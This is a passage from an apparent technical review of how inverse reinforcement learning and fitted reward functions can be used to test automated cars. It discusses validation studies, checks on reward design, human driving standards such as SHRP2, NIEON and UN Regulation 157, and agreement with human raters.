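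However, the data may not be varied enough to determine the weights. Suppose that in every recorded scene, the candidates that come closer to the car ahead are also faster, and closeness always equals 1 minus speed deficit. Weights of 2 on speed deficit and 1 on closeness then predict the same choices as weights of 1 and 0. But a car under test that tailgates without going any faster loses points for closeness only under the first pair of weights.

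The restriction is also an assumption about what drivers care about. If it leaves out a factor that matters to them, the fit assigns that factor's influence to whichever features vary with it.

Another option is to observe the same drivers in several environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Dry and icy roads might qualify, since the same braking slows a car less on ice. But this only works if the drivers' preferences are the same in both environments.

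Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, accepts the ambiguity and reports it. It gives each possible reward a probability according to how well it explains the demonstrations and how plausible it was beforehand:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

A tester can draw many rewards from this distribution, calculate the car's regret under each, and report a range of scores instead of one. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum (2018) used this idea in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to calculate an upper bound on regret that holds with a chosen probability. In a grid-navigation task and a simple driving simulation, their bounds were tighter and more accurate than bounds based on comparing average features.

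The ten pooled drives in the three-candidate example show how wide the range can be. Under the weights that fit these drives best, a car that drives B has a regret of 1.1. Two weights can produce any split of choices among three candidates, so suppose we start by treating every split as equally likely. After the ten drives, there is a 95% chance that the car's regret is below about 2.2, twice the best estimate. With a hundred drives in the same proportions, the best estimate stays at 1.1 and the bound falls to about 1.5.

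Bayesian IRL also lets a tester compare two cars by counting how often one has less regret than the other across the sampled rewards. If car X has less regret under only 60% of them, the tester shouldn't claim that it drives better. However, the range of regrets covers only the uncertainty within the model. Missing features, a biased sampler or misjudged headways could each put the true regret outside that range.

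### Predicting new driving

Because nobody knows the true weights, researchers usually test a fitted reward by how well it predicts driving they left out of the fit. The studies below tested rewards meant for planning driving or modeling drivers, and none scored a car under test.

Rosbach and colleagues compared learned weights with weights a planning expert had tuned by hand. Both used the same 12 features, including speed, acceleration, jerk, and distance to the lane centre and the kerb. They measured how far the planner's best trajectory was from the path a human had driven on separate test stretches, over 944 planning cycles on straight road and 369 on curvy road. Learning reduced the average distance by 22% on straight road and 4% on curvy road when training started from the expert's weights, and by 73% and 43% when it started from random weights.

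The learned rewards therefore improved on the expert's, but the comparison gave them an advantage. The expert had tuned a single reward for general driving, while each learned reward specialised in either straight or curvy roads. The scenes were also static, so the result doesn't show how drivers weigh the gap to another car, which a tester would most want to know about a merge.

Huang and colleagues tested their rewards in motorway traffic against two simpler models. The error after 5 seconds was 2.07 metres with separate rewards and 2.68 metres with a shared reward. It was 4.50 metres with the Intelligent Driver Model combined with a standard rule for changing lanes, and 4.99 metres with a model that assumes every car keeps its present velocity.

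The fitted rewards had an easier test, however, because their error was the distance from the true position to the nearest of the three most probable trajectories, while each simpler model made only one prediction. The overlap between fitting and test stretches probably also helped the separate rewards. The advantage over the simpler models is probably real, but we can't tell from this comparison how large it is.

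Comparing versions of the fitted reward is more informative, because each had three guesses. When Huang and colleagues removed the feature for braking forced on other drivers, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.20 metres for the separate rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres for the shared one. This suggests that people consider the drivers behind them, as a tester scoring a merge would hope.

These errors were also calculated using the surrounding cars' recorded movements. When the researchers used forecasts instead, the error rose to 2.32 metres for the separate rewards but barely changed for the shared reward, at 2.72 metres. They warn that their reward is fitted to rank the trajectories their sampler generates and may not work as a general reward for driving.

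In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig tested whether a common set of features leaves out something drivers care about. They fitted two rewards to lane changes from NGSIM and highD. The baseline had five features: distance from the target lane, difference from the average speed of nearby traffic, turning rate, closeness to the cars ahead, and closeness to the car behind in the target lane. The second reward added two features that give closeness more weight when a nearby car behaves unpredictably. They measured unpredictability by running an existing prediction network on each nearby car and recording the network's error over the previous 0.2 seconds.

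On 163 test lane changes, the extra features reduced the model's average distance from the human's path by 5.86%. The reduction ranged from 1% to 4% on the I-80 recordings and from 8% to 14% on US-101. It was 6% on highD, which had only eight test lane changes. In one case, the car behind in the target lane sped up to close the gap. The human waited, and so did the model with the extra features, but the baseline model cut in.

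Samavi and colleagues concede that adding almost any new feature might improve the fit. Testing on new lane changes reduces this concern, since a useless feature shouldn't help there on average. But the prediction network's errors may also come from poor tracking, so on NGSIM the new features could partly measure tracking errors. A stronger test would compare them with the same features computed after shuffling the unpredictability values between cars. If the effect is real, a score based on the five usual features would treat a car that hangs back from an erratic driver as merely slow.

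Different situations may also need different features. In *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions*, Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) reviewed the cost functions in use and fitted costs to human driving in three kinds of scenario. They found that the suitable cost functions differed substantially between scenarios. A tester who fits a reward to motorway driving therefore can't assume it describes what the same people want at a junction.

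### A fitted model that crashed

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink used a more demanding test in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They checked whether the model performed the right manoeuvre, rather than measuring the distance between predicted and actual paths. A path that ends a metre or two from the human's can look accurate by distance even though it runs into a car in the next lane.

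They rebuilt an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) driver model from an earlier paper about planning around human drivers. Its reward has four features: speed, lane keeping, staying on the road, and distance from other cars. They took 5,581 changes to the left lane from the highD dataset and fitted separate weights to each. The fit failed for 2,302 of them. In 97% of the failures, the fitting procedure was moving toward a weight that would reward drivers for missing their desired speed, which the researchers had set at each vehicle's highest recorded speed.

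They then put each of the 3,279 successfully fitted models in the scene it had been fitted to, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move. Every human had changed lanes safely, but 40.2% of the models changed lanes, 26.7% collided with another vehicle, 18.1% stayed behind the car ahead and 15.0% left the road. When the models changed lanes, their average time gap to the car ahead was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for the humans, and they were closing in on it much faster.

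The distance feature explains many of the collisions. It penalises any position near another car, including one beside or just ahead of a car travelling at the same speed in the next lane. A human who moves into an ordinary gap in the left lane enters this penalised area, and the fitted reward can account for that move only if the penalty has a low weight. Entering the penalised area on the left still doesn't increase the model's reward, so the model stays in its lane. It then hits the car ahead because the same low weight applies to the penalty for being near that car.

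The planning horizon was also only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, whereas a lane change takes several seconds and may benefit the driver only later. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not test longer horizons. They also fitted each model to a single lane change, but they doubt that more data would have helped much because they attribute the failures to the features rather than the weights.

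The 40% is therefore not a general success rate for IRL. Siebinga and colleagues expect their explanation to apply to other models that use similar distance-based features, and say that models with different features need their own validation. Huang and colleagues' model measures closeness in seconds of headway, looks 5 seconds ahead, and uses 35 demonstrations for each driver, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the tested model. But its good results measure only distance from the human's path, so they don't show that it would pass the same test.

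Before using a fitted reward, a tester can generate and score complete trajectories for both the human's lane change and the model's crash. If the crash scores higher, the reward is useless for testing, because a car that changes lanes safely would have more regret than one that crashes. If the lane change scores higher, the model crashed because its planning horizon was too short, and the reward may still be usable.

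Newer work adds little evidence about the reward weights. TreeIRL and a paper on simulated traffic by Konstantinidis and colleagues, both from 2025, report how often the cars crashed and how far they strayed from human paths. These results depend on the whole system, and a good search or safety filter can make up for a poor reward.

### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to hand-written rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of those papers in detail.

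| Check | Sign of trouble | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring its outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A drive that people consider clearly worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | A trained car collects reward by driving badly | One mild case |
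| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the set-up | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Most of these rewards were meant for training a car, and a small crash penalty can help with training because a car penalized too heavily for crashing early on may learn never to move. So the counts don't show how often fitted rewards go wrong. But Knox and colleagues recommend the checks for learned rewards too, since there is no direct way to evaluate one without already knowing the right answer.

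A simple check on order of preference compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination, a car that stays parked, and a car that arrives safely. Nearly everyone would put the crash last and the safe arrival first. The reward from the original CARLA paper gives 1 point per metre travelled and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for a crash that causes total damage, and 2 if the car is entirely in the opposite lane. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and then crashes in the opposite lane halfway along scores 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. Staying parked scores 0 and arriving scores 1,003, so this reward ranks the crash above staying parked.

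A larger crash penalty can correct the order and still accept far too many crashes. If the penalty is X, the crash scores 501 − X. Driving is then worth the same as staying parked when the number of successful trips per crash is

(X − 501) / 1003

With a penalty of 1,000, the order is correct, but driving still scores higher than not driving even if the car crashes about once per kilometre. The penalty would have to be about 100 million to raise that threshold to one crash per 100,000 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the two rewards that rank the crash last. The threshold is one crash every 1.02 kilometres for one reward and every 0.11 kilometres for the other. By their rough estimate, even under the stricter of these, driving would score higher than not driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

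The same check works on a fitted reward. This example uses the weights from the ten pooled drives, 4.8 for speed deficit and 4.1 for closeness, and the collision weight of 10 that Huang and colleagues set by hand. If each decision covers 5 seconds, a 5-minute drive has 60 decisions. Ordinary driving resembles trajectory A and scores −2.2 per decision. A stationary car with nobody near it has a speed deficit of 1 and scores −4.8 per decision.

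| Outcome | One decision | Whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Crash (halfway, for the whole drive) | −12 | −76 |
| Stay parked | −5 | −288 |
| Drive safely | −2 | −131 |

The order is correct within a single decision. Over the whole drive, the crash ranks first because it ends the drive early, so the car avoids the negative reward from the remaining 30 decisions. If we count the crashed car as stationary for the rest of the 5 minutes, its total falls to −220, which is worse than arriving but better than staying parked. The collision weight would have to be above 78 for the crash to rank last.

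Both columns use the same weights, so a reward can describe short-term choices well and still give absurd totals. People's choices among 5-second trajectories don't reveal how much a whole decision is worth, just as they don't reveal the constant for each scenario, so totals over different numbers of decisions can rank in almost any order. The collision weight, which was set by hand, also needs a separate check.

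Many features in fitted rewards would also count as reward shaping under the first check. Distance to the lane centre describes a way of driving, and a car that moves over to give a cyclist more room scores worse on it. Unless another feature measures the room left for cyclists, a fit can learn that drivers usually keep to the centre but not when they have a good reason to move away from it.

### Measuring how much two rewards differ

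A tester will often have several candidate rewards, perhaps from different samplers or datasets, and comparing their weights directly can mislead because of scaling and shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a better comparison, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

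distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. It is quick to calculate because it needs no training or planning. But it depends on the chosen transitions, and Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that some of these transitions may be physically impossible. For example, a learned reward can give almost any value to a car that jumps sideways, and those values affect the distance. Wulfe and colleagues propose a version that stays closer to transitions that can happen.

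For rewards that score whole trajectories, a tester can apply the same distance formula to the candidates in one scenario, because correlation already removes differences in scale and any added constant. In the three-candidate example, counting C twice changed the fitted weights from (4.8, 4.1) to (7.0, 5.0). The rewards for A, B and C under the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.93, which gives a distance of 0.19.

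Even a distance this small can affect a test result. Under the first weights, a car that drives B and a car that drives C both have a regret of about 1.1. Under the second, the car that drives C has a regret of 1.8, while the other stays at 1.1. The distance shows that the two fits disagree, but not which one is closer to what drivers want.

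## Are ordinary drivers a fair standard?

A reward can describe exactly what drivers want and still be a poor standard, because drivers sometimes want the wrong things. Most recordings come from people who weren't selected for their driving. They speed and glance at their phones, but they also know how to share a busy junction. A tester who uses them as a standard needs to know which of these habits the score will reward.

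### What "expert" means

Papers on IRL usually call the people in the recordings experts, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In the mathematics, an expert is anyone whose driving is the best available, or nearly so, under some unknown reward. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives the condition as

average total reward of the expert's driving ≥ average total reward of any other way of driving

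A habitual tailgater meets this condition under a reward that favours tailgating, so the label is no praise of anyone's driving.

Developers of automated cars more often mean professional skill, as with the skilled or expert driving behind DriveIRL and TreeIRL.

The usual research data come from drivers who were checked for a driving licence at most. NGSIM's cameras and highD's drones filmed whoever drove past. Simulator studies mostly recruit volunteers. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues checked that their 15 students had valid licences. In *MAVERIC* (2023), Schrum, Sumner and colleagues recruited 30 people, four of them professional drivers, by word of mouth and mailing lists to train a system that imitates individual drivers.

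Each of those four drove aggressively, cautiously and in their own style, so the 30 participants supplied 38 sets of driving data. A skilled driver can drive well in any of these styles, so skill alone doesn't determine which one should be the standard. Replacing ordinary drivers with professionals should remove clumsy control and missed hazards from the demonstrations, but someone would still have to tell the professionals how much speed to trade for distance.

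### The case for ordinary drivers

An automated car shares the road with ordinary drivers, who expect it to behave roughly as they would. Hecker and colleagues wanted human-like cars for this reason. If an automated car stops instead of taking a gap in traffic that almost anyone would take, the driver behind may not be ready to brake.

Drivers also follow unwritten conventions. Koev points out that people negotiate tight merges and ambiguous junctions mostly without explicit signals, by inferring each other's intentions. For example, where nobody clearly has priority, a driver can edge forward to show the others that they mean to go. nuPlan's checks on progress and time to collision don't measure these conventions. A fitted reward could reflect them, provided its features measure how other drivers respond.

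Ordinary driving is also cheap to record in bulk. The drones used for highD filmed far more people than any company could hire as professional drivers. A large sample matters most when a tester ranks the car among human drivers, because the accuracy of the rank depends on the sample.

### The case against

Schrum and colleagues asked people in a simulator to drive at their usual speed on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour. Among the 24 people who later tested the system, average speeds ranged from 54.5 miles per hour for the least aggressive to 78.6 for the most aggressive. Suppose a tester fits a reward to drivers like these and takes their desired speed to be 65. A car that keeps to the limit then has a speed deficit of 10/65, or about 0.15. With the weight of 4.8 from the ten pooled drives, it loses about 0.74 in reward on every decision compared with a car that drives at 65. Because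 the law sets the limit, the tester can fix this by measuring the deficit from the limit and checking for speeding separately.

Following distance has no such agreed limit. Fischer, Werling and colleagues note in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing* that human drivers often keep a shorter gap than the one required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal rule for how much distance a car needs in case the car ahead brakes hard. Many of the recorded drivers would fail under this rule, but a tester who takes the recordings as the standard would treat their short gaps as normal.

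Inattention is harder to spot. In a recording, a driver who brakes late because of a phone looks the same as one who doesn't mind getting close, and the learned reward function treats late braking as a preference in both cases.

Recordings also contain very few emergencies. The largest study of everyday driving, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), put cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers for up to three years. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched all the SHRP2 recordings for crashes and added about 300,000 random segments of normal driving. Removing segments with missing or unsuitable data left 55,920 normal segments and 90 crashes.

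Researchers sometimes make up for the shortage by taking a recording in which nobody crashed and simulating what would have happened if the driver hadn't reacted. Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, found that crashes generated this way were very different from reconstructions of real crashes, and less severe. A tester who used the generated crashes would therefore judge cars on emergencies that are too mild.

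Staging emergencies in a simulator brings back the problem that participants know they can't get hurt. They also can't be fined, and this lack of consequences may explain some of the speeding in the MAVERIC study.

### When the average fits nobody

Ordinary drivers also differ from one another. Suppose a driver joining a motorway can go first, wait, or hesitate, which means moving out and then dropping back. Going first forces the driver behind to brake, waiting delays the joining driver, and hesitating causes half as much braking and half as much delay. Suppose also that half the drivers in the recordings are assertive and go first, the other half are considerate and wait, and nobody hesitates.

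Drivers in these recordings average 0.5 for both delay and forced braking, so a single fitted reward has to reproduce those averages. Equal weights on the two features do this as well as any others. All three manoeuvres then have the same reward, so the model predicts that a third of drivers will hesitate.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Forced braking | Regret, assertive drivers' reward | Regret, considerate drivers' reward | Regret, single reward |
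|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hesitate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the assertive drivers' reward weights delay at 4 and forced braking at 1, and the considerate drivers' reward reverses these weights. A car that hesitates scores badly under both groups' rewards but perfectly under the single reward.

Koev describes two problems with learning a reward from recordings of mixed driving styles. If conflicting styles are equally common, the fit may settle on one arbitrarily or swing between them. If most drivers are safe and a few are dangerous, the reward partly reflects the dangerous driving, and a car trained on that reward crashes more often than one trained on a safe driver alone.

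In HAD-Gen, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by fitting a separate reward to each group of drivers. But they grouped drivers by time headway and by how fast each was closing on the car ahead, so a driver whom others keep cutting in on can be put in the aggressive group without choosing to follow closely. Sorting drivers by how close they get to other cars also partly guarantees that the groups will seem to care about closeness to different degrees.

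In new conditions, 91% of the simulated drivers that Wang and colleagues trained on these rewards reached their goals, and 6.9% collided. That was better than earlier methods, but people crash on far fewer than 7% of their drives. Something that keeps real drivers safe is still missing from the separate rewards or from the training based on them.

Multi-intent IRL finds the groups and their rewards together. It assumes that there are K types of driver, each with its own reward, and that nobody knows which type produced which recording. The fit looks for the rewards R₁ to R_K and the assignments z that maximise

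P(recording 1 | reward of its type) × P(its type) × P(recording 2 | reward of its type) × P(its type) × …

A common way to do this is to alternate between two steps. The first estimates how likely each driver is to belong to each type, and the second refits each type's reward, giving more weight to the drivers most likely to belong to it. In the merging example, assertive drivers go first with a probability of 0.79 and considerate drivers with a probability of 0.04. If the two types are equally common, a driver who goes first is about 95% likely to be assertive.

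This stops a car from getting a perfect score for hesitating, but the tester still has to choose among the rewards. In Koev's method, the designer chooses a balance between the car's own progress and its effect on others, and the method pulls the reward towards that balance while learning from the whole mixture. He tested it only on artificial drivers in small grid worlds and a simulated intersection, not on real mixed traffic. The method does at least make the choice visible, whereas the balance in a pooled reward depends on which drivers were recorded.

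### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

One way to choose is to ask passengers. Basu and colleagues had 15 students each drive a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car in front slowed down. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through six of these tasks in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs, and changed the scenery and task order so that they wouldn't recognise their own. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

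Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They thought the style they preferred was their own, but there was little correlation between how they thought they drove and how they actually drove. Their preferences also depended on the situation.

This is a serious problem for using demonstrations as a standard. If these students are typical, a reward fitted to people's driving penalizes closeness less than those same people would want as passengers. More recordings wouldn't help, because people may not be able to demonstrate how they want to be driven. The evidence is limited, though, because twelve of the students were between 18 and 24, and all of them sat at a table in front of a projection screen, where they couldn't feel the car brake or turn.

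Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey with similar results. Most respondents wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves, but those who trusted AI and self-driving cars expected it to drive more like they did. Respondents answered questions about driving but did not ride in a car for the survey.

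Schrum and colleagues found more variety. Their system summarises a person's observed driving style in three numbers, which it uses to set the speed, following distance and timing of lane changes. It can also make the style more or less aggressive, using a scale based on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The 24 test participants first drove on a two-lane motorway with light traffic, in a simulator that reproduces a car's motion. They then rode with the system driving in a copy of their own style, a more aggressive version, a more cautious version, and a style that was equally aggressive but differed in other ways.

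The copies were fairly close, matching participants' speed with 94% accuracy and their time headway with 80% accuracy. More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. On competence, 62.5% rated the cautious version at least as highly as the copy. More conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version more highly, which doesn't fit earlier findings that aggressive drivers want a calmer car.

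The copy in this study also drove more tidily than the participant. Its controllers made every lane change smoothly and kept a safe gap, while Basu and colleagues tried to reproduce what their students had done. The students may have disliked their own driving partly because of their mistakes. Schrum and colleagues describe their analysis of preferences as exploratory, and with so many correlations among 24 people, a few will look convincing by chance.

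Both studies aimed to personalise a car for its owner, but a car also affects people other than its passengers. In the merging example, a passenger in a hurry may be happy to go first, and the driver behind then has to brake. Passengers' preferences can help set the weights on comfort and closeness, but they are a poor guide to the weight on forcing other drivers to brake.

### Learning from imperfect drivers

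The simplest remedy is to leave out bad drivers or give good ones more weight. In the merging example, suppose a tester gives the considerate drivers four times the weight of the assertive ones. The averages that the reward has to reproduce are now 0.8 for delay and 0.2 for forced braking. Waiting becomes the best option, hesitating has a regret of about 1.1, and going first has a regret of about 2.1. These scores are sensible, but they depend on the tester's decision to favour considerate drivers. Filtering and weighting work only if the tester can already recognise good driving, at least roughly. They also discard information, because drivers who get into trouble show how to recover from it.

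Ranking asks for less. Somebody compares pairs of demonstrations and says which is better, without having to say why or by how much. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced a method called T-REX in 2019, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It fits a reward to such rankings using

P(A ranks above B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

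Learning a reward from rankings uses the maximum-entropy model with just two candidate drives, which a person judges instead of driving one. If people rank longer headways above shorter ones, the learned reward penalises following closely and can favour a gap longer than any in the demonstrations. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, programs trained on rewards learned this way often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

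The method assumes that if some difference makes one demonstration better than another, more of that difference will make driving better still. But a longer headway improves driving only up to a point. Unless some of the rankings place an overcautious driver below a less cautious one, the reward function could learn to penalize only closeness, and it would then score a thirty-second gap above a sensible one.

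D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published later the same year, produces the rankings automatically. It trains a program to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the program's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This worked well in games and robot tasks too. In driving, noise mostly makes a car weave and jerk, so the rankings would probably be useful for judging smoothness but of little use for judging whether the usual one-second gap is too short.

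Logs from cars on the road already contain a third source of correction, takeovers, in which the person supervising an automated car takes control from it. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai to improve the planner that had been driving. They warn that drivers often step in too late, and sometimes step in when the car was doing nothing wrong.

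To allow for late reactions, the researchers shifted each human correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. If a driver swerved around a street cleaner at the last moment, the shifted version starts the same swerve sooner. On a sharply curved ramp, however, some shifted paths left the road because the correction only suited the spot where the driver had made it. They therefore added the planner's own 32 plans and random variations of them as alternatives.

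A neural network then learned to score all these candidates. Its training treated paths close to the recorded one as good during normal driving and after a person took over, but treated the recorded path as probably worse than the alternatives during the six seconds before each takeover. A candidate that scored clearly higher than the recording in those six seconds became the new training target.

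In 587 scenarios reconstructed from other takeovers, the original planner succeeded in 70.9%. It succeeded in 75.3% after training on the uncorrected human paths, and in 81.6% after training on paths corrected for the drivers' late reactions. So copying imperfect drivers helped even without the correction. The other traffic replayed its recorded movements, so the test didn't capture how other drivers would have responded.

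Takeovers are useful to a tester because they happen in situations that automated cars get into and that recordings of human driving may lack. But the six-second rule depends on people usually having a good reason to take over. A nervous supervisor who intervenes at every junction would train the network to rate normal junction driving as bad.

Fischer and colleagues avoid relying on demonstrations by learning from tests. Developers already write pass-or-fail tests for their planners, such as a requirement that the car restore a safe gap within four seconds. Let m be the margin by which the planner passes a test, negative if it fails. The method assumes that

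P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

and searches for the cost weights, and any other settings of the planner, that make passing all the tests most probable. A margin of −3 incurs a penalty of about 3.05, and a margin of +3 only 0.05. Increasing the margin further gains almost nothing, so the fit has little reason to favour ever larger gaps, as a fit to rankings might.

They tried this on cars following one another, using drone recordings from a merging road in China. With just six tests from three scenarios, they found settings that passed all six, and 24 of 30 tests in 15 new scenarios. However, they generated these tests from the recorded drivers, so ordinary drivers still set the standard. To pass, the planner had to finish with a gap no more than 1 metre shorter than the human's and a speed no more than half a metre per second lower.

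Anyone who relies on hand-written tests assumes that the people writing them know what good driving is. A tester might then ask why not apply the tests directly. The learned cost is useful in scenarios that no test covers, if the trade-offs carry over. Fischer and colleagues also show how to fit tests and demonstrations together. This looks promising for scoring cars, because tests could enforce speed limits and safe gaps while recorded drivers settle the finer trade-offs. They warn that this works badly when the two disagree, as they would if the tests set a speed limit that most of the drivers broke.

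### Explicit human standards

Safety assessors often set an explicit human standard instead. The standards below don't use a fitted reward, but they are all used to judge cars under test, which most of the learning methods are not.

NAVSIM's second version gives the car full marks on any check that the driver in the recorded scene failed. This makes sense if, for example, a van blocked the lane and the driver had to cross into the oncoming lane to pass it. A planner that does the same shouldn't lose points. But the rule also excuses bad driving. A car that runs a red light normally scores zero, but if the recorded driver also ran it, the car can score 1.00. The exemption covers the whole check, so if the driver clipped the edge of the drivable area, a car that drives along the pavement still gets full marks for staying on the road. A reward fitted to many drivers would excuse less, because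 one person's lapse would hardly change the weights.

Qian and colleagues compare a car with the population of human drivers instead. They chose 118 test cases from the 56,010 SHRP2 segments, with a method meant to represent ordinary driving and also cover rare and dangerous situations. A car passes a case if it doesn't crash. They weight the results by how common each kind of situation is to get a Scaling Risk, the car's crash risk relative to that of human drivers. A score of 2.5 means the car is 2.5 times as risky.

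Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* explains why it matters to compare automated cars and human drivers on the same cases. Companies choose where to launch, so their cars' early records may come from easier roads than most people drive on. But a score of 1 only means that a car is as safe as the average driver, and the average includes people who are tired or distracted.

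UN Regulation 157 sets a higher standard. It requires automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on the motorway, to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. An annex describes two mathematical models of such a driver as a guide to which crashes are preventable.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested the models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2. In each one, another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. They removed the volunteer's reaction, kept the volunteer's car at a constant speed, and let each model decide when to brake.

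The first model uses fixed thresholds. It detects a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The second uses fuzzy logic, which replaces fixed thresholds with degrees of danger. It predicts where both cars are heading and brakes harder when the risk is higher.

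| Response compared with the volunteer | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The threshold model's fixed reaction time explains its three crashes, which all involved cars that moved across quickly. Suppose the other car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line by the time the model can brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over.

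Only three of the 685 SHRP2 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes, so people nearly always succeeded in such situations. Using near-crashes, in which the human succeeded by definition, therefore did little to make the comparison unfair to the models. The sample leaves out distracted drivers and those who swerved instead of braking. The volunteers were still ordinary drivers who happened to be paying attention, and they did better than a model that regulators use to represent a careful driver. An automated car could match that model and still crash where most attentive people wouldn't.

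The fuzzy model, by contrast, can brake too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the volunteer, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. If it slows down because another car drifts harmlessly, it may avoid a crash when that car suddenly cuts in, even if no human could have avoided it. That crash would then count as preventable under the regulation. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need some measure of urgency, such as how fast the other car is moving sideways.

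Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is a model of someone who is sober and never looks away, which no real driver manages all the time. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that something unexpected is happening, with settings fitted to human reactions in real conflicts. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) tested NIEON and Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes, with each replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software prevented 75% of the crashes and NIEON 62.5%. Waymo built the car, the model and the simulation, so an independent test would be more convincing.

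NIEON and the UN models describe only how a driver responds once a conflict has begun. To judge a merge that creates a conflict, a tester also needs to know how people merge when nothing goes wrong. Recordings of ordinary drivers show this better than any of these models.

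## Do the scores agree with people who judge driving?

Someone who watches two cars handle the same junction can usually say which drove better, and a tester can check whether that car also got the better score. The tester doesn't need to know anyone's true reward weights, and the check works whether the score comes from a fitted reward, a set of rules or a neural network.

### Counting agreement

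In the usual test, raters see two trajectories from the same scenario and choose the better one. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, count how often the score makes the same choice:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the preferred trajectory has the higher score / all pairs

Guessing gives 50%. Raw reward is enough here because both trajectories start from the same state.

Suppose that in the three-candidate example raters prefer A to B, A to C, and C to B. The weights after one step of fitting, (0.67, 1.0), rank all three pairs as the raters do. The weights from the sampler that produced C twice, (7.0, 5.0), rank B above C, so they match the raters on only two of the three pairs. Ratings can therefore help a tester choose between two fits when the distance between them shows only that they differ.

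Raters also disagree with each other. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, measure this for each pair as

agreement = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters who preferred each trajectory. A split of 10 to 4 gives 0.43, an even split gives 0, and a unanimous choice gives 1.

How often raters agree with each other limits how accurate any score can be. If a typical rater sides with the majority on 84% of pairs, a score that always matches the majority will be only about 84% accurate when tested against that rater. Without measuring agreement, a tester can't tell whether a score with 80% accuracy is near the limit or makes many real mistakes.

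### A crowd of drivers and a book of rules

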